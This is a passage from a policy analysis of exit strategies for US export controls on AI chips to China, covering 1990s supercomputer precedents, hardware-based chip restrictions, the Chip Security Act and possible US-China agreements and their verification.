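GAO showed that the government had justified its decisions poorly, but not that the decisions were wrong. Johnson told senators that his team had not tried to work out the right threshold (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999)). The best evidence of harm came from an Energy Department study, which concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, especially if a treaty banned tests. The study appeared in June 1998,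 two and a half years after the government had relaxed the rules. Without similar studies of other weapons, it is impossible to say whether the relaxation was a lasting exit that still met the security aim.

### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

By 2000, buyers could exceed the limit without importing a controlled computer by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit announced that August.

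Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single high-performance computers. Experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. In 2001, the Defense Department concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer, while the State Department argued that clusters had made effective control impossible. Both could be right, depending on the task, because a cluster works well on problems that users can split into separate parts but badly when the parts must constantly exchange data.

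MTOPS could not capture this difference because it depended mostly on processor speed and ignored how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In December 2005, an international group of exporting countries approved a new measure, which counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or longer. The United States adopted this measure, expressed in "weighted teraflops", in February 2006 and set a new limit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president had not fully met the requirements of the 1998 act.

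The new measure suited scientific simulations, but it would miss most of the computing power of today's AI chips, which mainly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. An exit condition based on a technical measure can therefore become outdated even if officials keep raising the threshold.

### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In 1949, the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom kept a common list of controlled goods and could stop a member from exporting them. It ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict.

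The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Members still agree on common lists of controlled goods and tell one another about sensitive sales and refusals, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. No member can block another's sale, and a member may sell what another has just refused to supply.

This made it easier for a single country to relax its rules. When the United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the other members were still at 28,000, so American companies could sell computers that their foreign rivals could export only with a licence. State Department officials thought acting alone might make it harder to reach agreement on other controls. The arrangement is less useful to a country that wants to restrict sales, because that country needs the other suppliers to join in and cannot veto their exports. Washington therefore has to persuade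 or press the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

### The three premises applied to AI chips

China can clearly use advanced AI chips, since its models are only months behind American ones. It is less clear which uses the controls should prevent. When BIS explained its 2022 rule, it named weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, but officials have not published a list of military uses of AI and the compute each needs. Goodman and colleagues recommended such a list for supercomputers. A list for AI would need frequent updates, because the compute needed for any given AI capability keeps falling.

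Whether governments can still control AI chips depends on what they measure. Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, well above the 4,800 at which American chips need a licence. If officials used the 1995 method to compare single chips, as it was used to compare single computers, they would find the American threshold too low. They might discount the 910C because some of its parts come from abroad, but comparing single chips would still leave out the main effect of the controls, which is to limit how many good chips China has.

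Quantity mattered less for most of the uses the 1995 study examined than it does for AI. An engineer who wanted to simulate an explosion or design a submarine needed one computer that was fast enough, and a second one added little. An AI developer can always use more chips for training, experiments or running models, so AI has no equivalent of the 190,000 MTOPS that could meet 98 percent of the Pentagon's needs.

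The study's exit condition therefore doesn't work if the aim is to stay ahead in AI generally, because the upper bound rises with every advance at the frontier and the lower bound may never overtake it. The method could still work for a narrower aim, such as denying China a model with a particular hacking ability. Officials could estimate the compute needed to build and run such a model, and stop relying on chip controls for that purpose once China could get that much despite them.

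Unlimited demand for compute also makes smuggling and clustering chips less damaging to the controls. In the 1990s, sixteen or seventeen smuggled computers were a serious failure because even that few could be enough for an important job. By one estimate, smuggled chips now provide a fifth of China's AI compute, yet the United States still has about ten times as much compute in total. Huawei links hundreds of weaker chips to match a smaller American system, but American companies can also build clusters, with more and better chips.

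American dominance is a weaker reason to expect a different outcome this time. American companies also led the computer market in the 1990s, and their sales undermined the controls because nobody could track so many fast processors. Nvidia now sells AI chips by the million, far more than the few thousand units that the 1995 study described as hard to track. But a buyer who wants to compete at the frontier needs tens of thousands of these chips and a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

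Controls on chipmaking tools make a bigger difference. In the early 1990s, Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western ones put over a million on a chip. This weakness mattered less because Western processors were sold worldwide and a smuggler could fit tens or hundreds of them in a suitcase. Today the United States and its allies restrict both the best chips and the machines that make them, so China can't easily replace the chips it is unable to import with its own.

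The precedent is also weak evidence of what Washington would do at chip parity, because Chinese, Indian and Russian computers were still far behind when the United States relaxed its limits in the 1990s. It relaxed them because its own mass-market products had come to exceed the limits, its industry wanted to export and its main adversary had collapsed. When China later became a stronger rival, the United States again restricted its access to supercomputing, in the October 2022 rule that also introduced the AI chip controls.

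## Exporting chips with built-in restrictions

In the 1990s, American officials had to inspect exported supercomputers in person. Chipmakers could now build some of these checks into AI chips. A government could then relax its controls on chips with hardware that verifies their location or limits their use, and keep stricter rules for the rest. This would be a lasting exit if the hardware achieved the security aim as well as a ban does.

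Current licence conditions depend mostly on buyers' promises and slow investigations. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American export blacklist. In 2024, US authorities began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department did not blacklist it until 23 November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

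### Market access as a reward

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposes that the government specify the security properties it wants and set looser export limits for chips that have them. Chipmakers would choose how to build in these properties and have to show that they work. An ordinary ban gives a chipmaker little reason to make its chips harder to smuggle or misuse, because the ban applies either way.

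BIS has done something similar before. In 2016, it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet this standard. Encryption was an easier condition to set because the methods already existed, whereas some of the proposed chip features don't exist yet.

Burga designed the proposal for the Diffusion Rule, whose licence-free limit equalled about 1,700 Nvidia H100s a year for each company. In countries with a high risk of smuggling, the proposal would have cut the limit to 200 but kept it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. At the prices of the time, certification would have allowed up to $37.5 million a year in extra sales to each company. The rule is no longer in force, but BIS could offer a similar incentive by waiving the licences it now requires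 for Malaysia and similar destinations if the chips are certified.

This proposal tightens the limits on ordinary chips instead of loosening them for secure ones, so the controls would be no weaker than before if the security features failed. An exit for China would not have this protection, because the United States would be selling chips that it now withholds. If their security features failed, the United States could stop further sales but not recover the chips already in China. Burga says exporting such chips to China or Russia would be unsafe, because a determined government might get around any of the features.

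### From location checks to programmable guarantees

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings reflect one researcher's reading of the published literature, and companies may have made more progress in private. Four kinds of mechanism matter most for exports:

| Mechanism | What it needs | What it establishes | Ansari's rating |
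|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Timed replies from the chip to trusted servers | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Limit on linking chips | A cap on data speeds outside an approved group of chips | The chips are hard to combine for a large training run | Speculative inside the chip; near-term for outside limits on cluster size |
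| Metering | A count of the calculations each chip performs | How much computing a group of chips has done | Needs research |
| Programmable guarantee | A second processor in a tamper-resistant case | The chip has followed, or will follow, agreed rules | Needs research |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server and cannot be in China. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K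 GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell most countries apart.

A location check's main weakness is that it doesn't show who is using the chip. It could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China, and so could justify easier sales to Malaysia. It would do little to make sales to China safer, because officials would learn that a chip was in Shenzhen but not whether a bank or the army was using it. A chip could also fail to reply for an innocent reason, so officials would still need inspectors.

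Limits on linking chips are meant to allow ordinary use but prevent frontier training, in which thousands of chips exchange data. In one version, chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it.

Such limits become less effective as developers find ways to train models with less communication. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether these methods can scale to frontier models, which are much larger. Ansari found no research on which speed limit would block frontier training while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Even a limit that blocked frontier training would let a country run many copies of a finished model, because each copy needs only a small group of chips.

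Metering could build on counters that Nvidia's H100 already has, but engineers designed those to find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the figures. A purpose-built design would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, using about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would fail once the allowance ran out unless a regulator renewed it. In another design, a chip whose licence expired would run at 1 percent of its normal performance.

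A meter shows how much computing took place but not what it was for. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount used in training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Running an existing model to answer customers' questions could produce the same count. A government that wanted to deny China a particular capability would also have to keep lowering the allowance as methods improved and the capability took less computing to achieve.

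The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a second processor that monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. The hardware sits inside a case that wipes the secret keys if someone breaks in. The second processor could sign records that prove how much compute a training run used, which data went into it, or that a certain operation never took place. Because this processor is programmable, governments could change the rules without replacing the chips.

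FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the AI chip. The main weakness is that the restrictions depend entirely on this processor and its case, which a rival government could study in its own laboratories.

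Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to withstand every attack by a government, as long as an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. But China would have to let inspectors in. Without inspections, the United States would depend entirely on the hardware being secure, which is the risk Burga wants to avoid.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Congress is close to requiring a modest version of these checks. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would make regulators track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters. That May, eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location (Reuters, 2025).

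The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version does not force chipmakers to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch, and it lets the commerce secretary waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. The Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would meet that requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the text does not require these audits to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, since a buyer who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

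Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, but the Act was not yet law. The Act's main requirement adds a condition to exports without offering lighter controls in return, so it is only half of what Burga proposed. It could still bring location checks into use, and a later government could then offer lighter controls in return for them.

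The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips.

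On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on the customer's servers that collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the program also confirms cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia has not said when it will start requiring the program or exactly how it will verify locations. The program covers more than 100,000 chips, which is few compared with the millions Nvidia sells.

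### Chinese suspicion of hidden controls

A buyer may suspect that a chip with a location check also contains a hidden off-switch. When Nvidia launched its tracking service, it denied that its chips had a "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* (2025). Chinese authorities had already raised security concerns about the H20, and The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA* (2026) mentions regulators' worries about security risks from Nvidia's chips.

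Some Chinese buyers seem not to share these worries. The Wire China found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had blacklisted for military ties. Some of the tenders specified Nvidia chips.

People have suspected hidden weaknesses in American technology before. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Foster's original plan also shows that some American lawmakers openly wanted chips that would not start without a licence.

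Even a modest risk of a shutdown could make an American chip less attractive than a Chinese one. Huawei's 910C has about 76 percent of the H200's processing power. Suppose an H200 lasts five years and, at the start of each year, there is a 10 percent chance that the United States permanently disables it. On average, it would provide 74 percent of the computing it would have provided without that risk. A buyer who could get either chip at the same price would get slightly more computing from the 910C.

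### What happens as Chinese chips improve

Conditions attached to American chips bind only buyers who still need the chips. In early 2026, Chinese companies wanted H200s enough to bargain over the terms. According to Khaleej Times, Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for feedback on the conditions that the US government planned to impose, and the two companies sent back edits.

The better the home-made alternative, the less a buyer will give up to get an American chip. If prices are equal and both kinds of chip are plentiful, the largest loss of performance that a buyer would accept is the difference between them:

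| Chinese chip's processing power, as a share of the American chip's | Largest loss a buyer would accept |
|---|---|
| 33% (Huawei 910C and Nvidia B200) | 67% |
| 76% (Huawei 910C and Nvidia H200) | 24% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | None |

As long as Chinese chips are scarce, many companies would also accept American ones, even heavily restricted ones. The restrictions will therefore continue to have some effect until China can match American chips in both volume and quality.

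But the restrictions can stop protecting the security aim well before then, because developers can divide their work between restricted American chips and unrestricted Chinese ones. Suppose China has 10 units of compute, six from American chips with built-in limits that prevent frontier training and four from Chinese chips without limits. If frontier training takes three units, developers can do all of it on Chinese chips and use the American ones for everything else. The limits would restrict training only if it needed more than four units. Selling China the restricted chips could help its frontier training by freeing Chinese chips from other work.

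Built-in restrictions are least effective against uses that need few chips. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling to China, told The Wire China that the country has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". If that is true, restrictions on American chips cannot block military uses even now.

The more ambitious mechanisms may also arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in early 2027, they would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. In Ansari's scenarios, the United States and its allies lose their dominance in chipmaking between about 2032 and 2036, and with it the ability to require such features. The mechanisms would therefore be both widespread and enforceable for at most three and a half years, and possibly not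 at all.

### Putting restrictions in a rival's own chips

After China reaches chip parity, built-in restrictions can limit its computing only if Chinese chips carry them too, which requires China's consent. If Chinese factories still depended on foreign tools, the United States and its allies could offer tools in exchange for that consent, but China could refuse.

Chinese officials would first have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that experts from both sides could review an existing design, or create a new one together and justify each choice so that neither side could hide a weakness in it. If the countries didn't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Using two processors might raise the added cost from 5 percent to 10 percent.

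Both sides would also need to watch production, because a factory could depart from an agreed design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of about one finished device in a thousand. The chance that the sample includes at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 100 compromised devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore be much more likely to detect an attempt to compromise a whole training cluster than an attempt to compromise a few devices.

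Either country could still evade the restrictions by secretly making or stockpiling powerful chips that lack the restricting hardware. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering chip factories, data centres and any AI chips without that hardware. China would be unlikely to accept such oversight unless the United States accepted it for its own chips, so the condition of sale would become an agreement between the two countries.

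## Replacing controls with an agreement between rivals

Under this kind of agreement, the United States and China would each limit their own AI development or chips in return for limits on the other's. The United States could then end its export controls, and its security would depend on China keeping the agreement rather than on China lacking chips. This exit doesn't require China to need anything from American factories, so the two countries could in principle take it even after China catches up.

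### What the United States has to offer

A control is useful in bargaining only if the other side would give something up to have it removed. China would give up the most while it is far behind, because that is when imported chips would add the most to its compute. Once its own factories can supply its developers, an offer to lift the chip controls is worth almost nothing. An offer of chipmaking tools would keep its value longer.

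Part of the American offer has already lost its appeal. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence. He also thought China's chipmakers were probably many years behind. China may therefore refuse second-tier chips but still want Blackwell chips, rented computing power and tools.

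China may now give more to prevent new restrictions than to remove old ones it has adapted to. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and an economist at the bank Natixis said China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) had already concluded in May that Beijing wanted to prevent new controls.

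China has leverage too. It could reimpose controls on rare earths, and it had suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November. Washington may therefore have to trade its chip concessions for minerals, as it did with access to chip-design software in July 2025. It could not then use those concessions to obtain limits on AI.

An American president can also give away a concession by promising it in advance. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years. If Chinese officials believe that, they have less reason to offer anything for those chips now.

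### An early and a late bargain

Parity weakens the American offer, but it may also give both countries more reason to want limits. While Chinese models are weaker, American officials have less to fear from them and more to lose by holding back their own developers. At parity, neither country has a lead to protect, and each faces a rival whose AI is as dangerous as its own.

The table below gives invented values for a bargain struck early, with China well behind, and for one struck late, at parity in both models and chips:

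| Item | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| China's gain if the United States ends the controls | 50 | 5 |
| American loss from ending the controls | 40 | 5 |
| American gain from limits on Chinese AI | 20 | 50 |
| China's gain from limits on American AI | 50 | 50 |
| Cost to the United States of limits on its own AI | 60 | 30 |
| Cost to China of limits on its own AI | 30 | 30 |

The United States could end the controls in exchange for limits on Chinese AI alone, or both countries could accept limits as the controls end:

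| Bargain | China's payoff | American payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Early, limits on China only | 50 − 30 = +20 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Early, limits on both | 50 + 50 − 30 = +70 | 20 − 40 − 60 = −80 |
| Late, limits on China only | 5 − 30 = −25 | 50 − 5 = +45 |
| Late, limits on both | 5 + 50 − 30 = +25 | 50 − 5 − 30 = +15 |

Only the late bargain that limits both sides leaves both countries better off. Early on, the United States would give up too much. By the time China reaches parity, American chips are worth too little to persuade it to accept limits that don't also apply to the United States.

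An early trade becomes possible if American officials value limits on Chinese AI at 30 instead of 20 and can lift the controls partly. China needs at least 60 percent of full access to make up for its loss of 30, and the United States can grant up to 75 percent before its loss exceeds its gain. Any share between the two leaves both countries better off. Whether an early trade is possible therefore depends heavily on how much American officials already fear Chinese AI.

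Even then, China might prefer to wait. The early trade, with 70 percent of the access, is worth only 5 to China, while the late bargain is worth 25. If China could have only one of them, it should wait when the late bargain has more than a one-in-five chance of happening, ignoring the chips it would go without in the meantime.

The late values also assume that parity makes both governments want limits. Parity might instead convince each of them that one more push would win the race. Each would then still gain little from limits and lose a lot by accepting them, and there might be no bargain acceptable to both at any stage.

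### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Existing models could stay in use.

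The coalition would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out even new training runs of that size.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak would need only 18 days to perform 10²² operations, but about five years to perform 10²⁴. An owner could therefore secretly carry out a run that needs approval but would struggle to carry out a banned one.

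These limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about four years. The coalition would therefore also ban research that advances general AI. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

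The two governments would be the first members of an executive council and could add others. They would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and work up to the full limits, much as past arms control agreements developed in stages.

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors and delay useful technology. They still think the agreement is worthwhile because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Officials who think the danger is much smaller, or who trust a leading country to manage it, would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that neither government has the political will for such a halt.

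Unlike the present export controls, the proposal includes possible exit conditions. Governments might lift the limits once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored development project was in place. These conditions concern the danger from AI rather than anyone's lead, though experts could dispute whether they had been met.

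### Trading chips for narrower commitments

A looser deal would leave both countries free to develop AI. For example, the United States might license better chips for Chinese data centres that admit inspectors, or license them in return for a promise that Chinese developers will test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The United States would give up less under such deals than under a halt, but it would also be less protected.

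Inspectors could check compliance with the first kind of deal fairly easily, because the seller would know how many chips it had shipped and where they should be. But the deal would cover only those chips, so China could do its most sensitive work on others.

A promise to test models is harder to check. A developer could submit one version and release another, or keep its most dangerous model for internal or military use. To know which models existed, inspectors would need access to the developer's computers as well as its published products.

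The US government has so far kept chip policy separate from safety commitments. Bessent said the understanding with China on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and the Commerce Department announced its tighter chip rules three days before the two presidents met in November.

### Two leaders restricting everyone else

An agreement between the United States and China would not stop other countries from catching up. Scher and colleagues expect that the next closest developer would do so within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, and could escalate to sanctions or more forceful measures against a country that tried to build superintelligence. Export controls would continue under this plan, but China would help enforce them instead of being their main target.

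Nuclear suppliers came to cooperate in a similar way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five nuclear-armed states and promised the others peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. In 1974 India, which had not signed, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They and several others published common guidelines in 1978. China joined the group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in 2004.

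The two superpowers remained enemies throughout the Cold War and kept their own weapons, but neither wanted more nuclear powers. They were roughly equal in nuclear strength by the 1970s, so the precedent fits the late bargain better than the early one. The precedent differs from CoCom, which the Western allies used against the Soviet bloc.

The United States needed Soviet help because the Soviet Union could supply reactors and fuel to countries that the West refused. China currently has few good AI chips to export because it is short of them itself, so its help would add little to chip controls on other countries. If China caught up in chips, it could supply anyone the United States turned away, and those controls would fail without its help.

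China's help already matters for models, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A country denied chips can still download these models and run them on whatever hardware it has. A joint regime would therefore need Beijing to stop its companies from publishing the most capable models. Even then, it could not withdraw the copies already in circulation, a problem nuclear suppliers never faced because uranium can't be copied.

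Other countries would probably resent such a regime. At a November 2026 summit in Barbados, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. The coalition could offer something similar, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes as a reward for joining.

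In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes a different coalition, in which democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that meet their standards. In principle, China could escape the controls by joining, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. That would require major political change in China, so in practice the controls would have no end date.

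### What inspectors would have to count

The designs require very different amounts of inspection:

| Agreement | What each side must verify | What is possible now |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on frontier training | All large groups of chips, how their owners use them, and AI research | Inspectors can visit known data centres, but cannot be sure of finding hidden ones |
| Chips in return for inspection | The location and use of exported chips | Sellers can supply records, and inspectors can visit if China agrees |
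| Testing before release | Which models exist, and whether developers release the versions they tested | Outsiders can test published models, but not secret ones |
| Joint limits on other countries | Each leader's exports of chips, tools and models | Anyone can see which models developers publish, but smuggling is hard to detect |

A strict limit on training is the hardest to verify because breaking it takes so few chips. Running at the same 40 percent of peak, a thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. By the estimate used earlier, Chinese companies have the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s for their most advanced models. A thousand is less than 0.03 percent of that, far smaller than the error in any existing count.

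A looser limit would be easier to enforce. If the two countries banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations, a violator would need 100,000 H100s to finish in the same 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, these would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But this limit would also allow much more capable models, so governments would have to choose between a stricter limit and one they could fully verify.

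Domestic production makes either count less certain. American companies know how many chips they have sold, even if smugglers later move some of them. Outsiders have to estimate what Chinese factories make, and their estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed fourfold. Suppose analysts can count foreign chips to within 10 percent and Chinese ones to within 50 percent. If foreign chips provide two-thirds of the 3.6 million H100 equivalents, the total could be wrong by 840,000. If all the chips were Chinese, it could be wrong by 1.8 million.

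Foreign toolmakers' sales records still provide a partial check, because they help analysts estimate how many chips a factory could make. As Chinese factories switch to domestic tools, outsiders will lose this information as well.

Inspectors would then have to work inside the factories. Aarne and Petrie, whose proposed secure AI chips would need this oversight, suggest security cameras and a permanent representative of each major bloc at every production site. Some machines could be set up so that they couldn't make a different design without an inspector's permission. The factory would send finished security processors to randomly chosen testing laboratories, so that nobody could arrange for a friendly laboratory to approve a faulty batch. National intelligence agencies would search for secret factories, as they already do for nuclear weapons programmes.

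China would have to open its most protected industry to foreign inspectors, and the United States and Taiwan would have to accept inspections too. Chip factories are large and few, so inspectors could find and watch them more easily than millions of finished chips. But inspectors would learn only what the factories make after inspections begin. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations of existing chips, because each government would assume the other was hiding some. The longer China produces chips without inspection, the larger this unknown stock becomes. An early agreement would therefore be easier to verify, though the two governments may have more reason to sign a late one.

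### Whether the United States needs a bargain

The think tank Chatham House doubts that chip controls are worth much in negotiations. Its *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons why chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Smugglers can get around the controls, developers can improve models without more computing power, and a country can benefit from spreading small models through its economy even if it lacks the best ones. Chatham House also says Washington's frequent policy changes have left its allies unsure what to plan for.

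These arguments show that controls cannot stop Chinese AI, but a control that only makes China's progress slower or more expensive can still have bargaining value, because China would give something up to remove it. China's threats over the remote-access rule, which came seven months after the Chatham House article, suggest that some controls still hurt. Better methods also help American developers. The argument about smuggling is stronger, because China will give up little for chips it can already get illegally.

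Chatham House recommends combining chip controls with limits on large training runs and on who can use advanced models or rent computing power. This would be harder to evade, but it would require close cooperation between allies, and China would remain a target rather than a partner.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk questioned whether the United States needs a deal. It argued that American developers could slow down without losing their lead, because Chinese developers gain about half a year by following them and would slow down too. If the government limited developers' compute or their use of AI to automate research, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

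If leading American developers gave up half of their compute, they would have 8 times as much as their Chinese counterparts instead of 16 times. Under the rough conversion used earlier, their lead would shrink by about 3.25 months, or roughly half of the current gap.

Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about slowing down alone. They expect that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The two views are closer than they look, because ChinaTalk describes a slowdown, not a complete stop. If the frontier stopped moving, a Chinese developer could still catch up to it, and ChinaTalk says little about what would happen after that.

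ChinaTalk's argument also depends on China remaining behind and short of chips, so it supports keeping the controls while the United States regulates its own developers. If China caught up, its developers would no longer need to follow, and a country that slowed down alone would soon fall behind. UN Secretary-General António Guterres objects more broadly, warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

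### Where the talks stand

In September 2026, the two governments agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They cover the same commitments, but the Chinese text calls the talks an "AI Dialogue" and the White House text calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. Neither quoted passage mentions training limits, chip counts or inspections. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

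A channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if one country's AI agents accidentally hacked the other's infrastructure. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that much depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A later deal could use any common tests they agreed on, although neither side has offered to let the other test its unreleased models.

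China officially favours cooperating to prevent AI misuse. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan reports in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). China has also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These statements commit China to talks, but not to limits on its own development.

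When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations would count as major. Compliance would be very hard to verify because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

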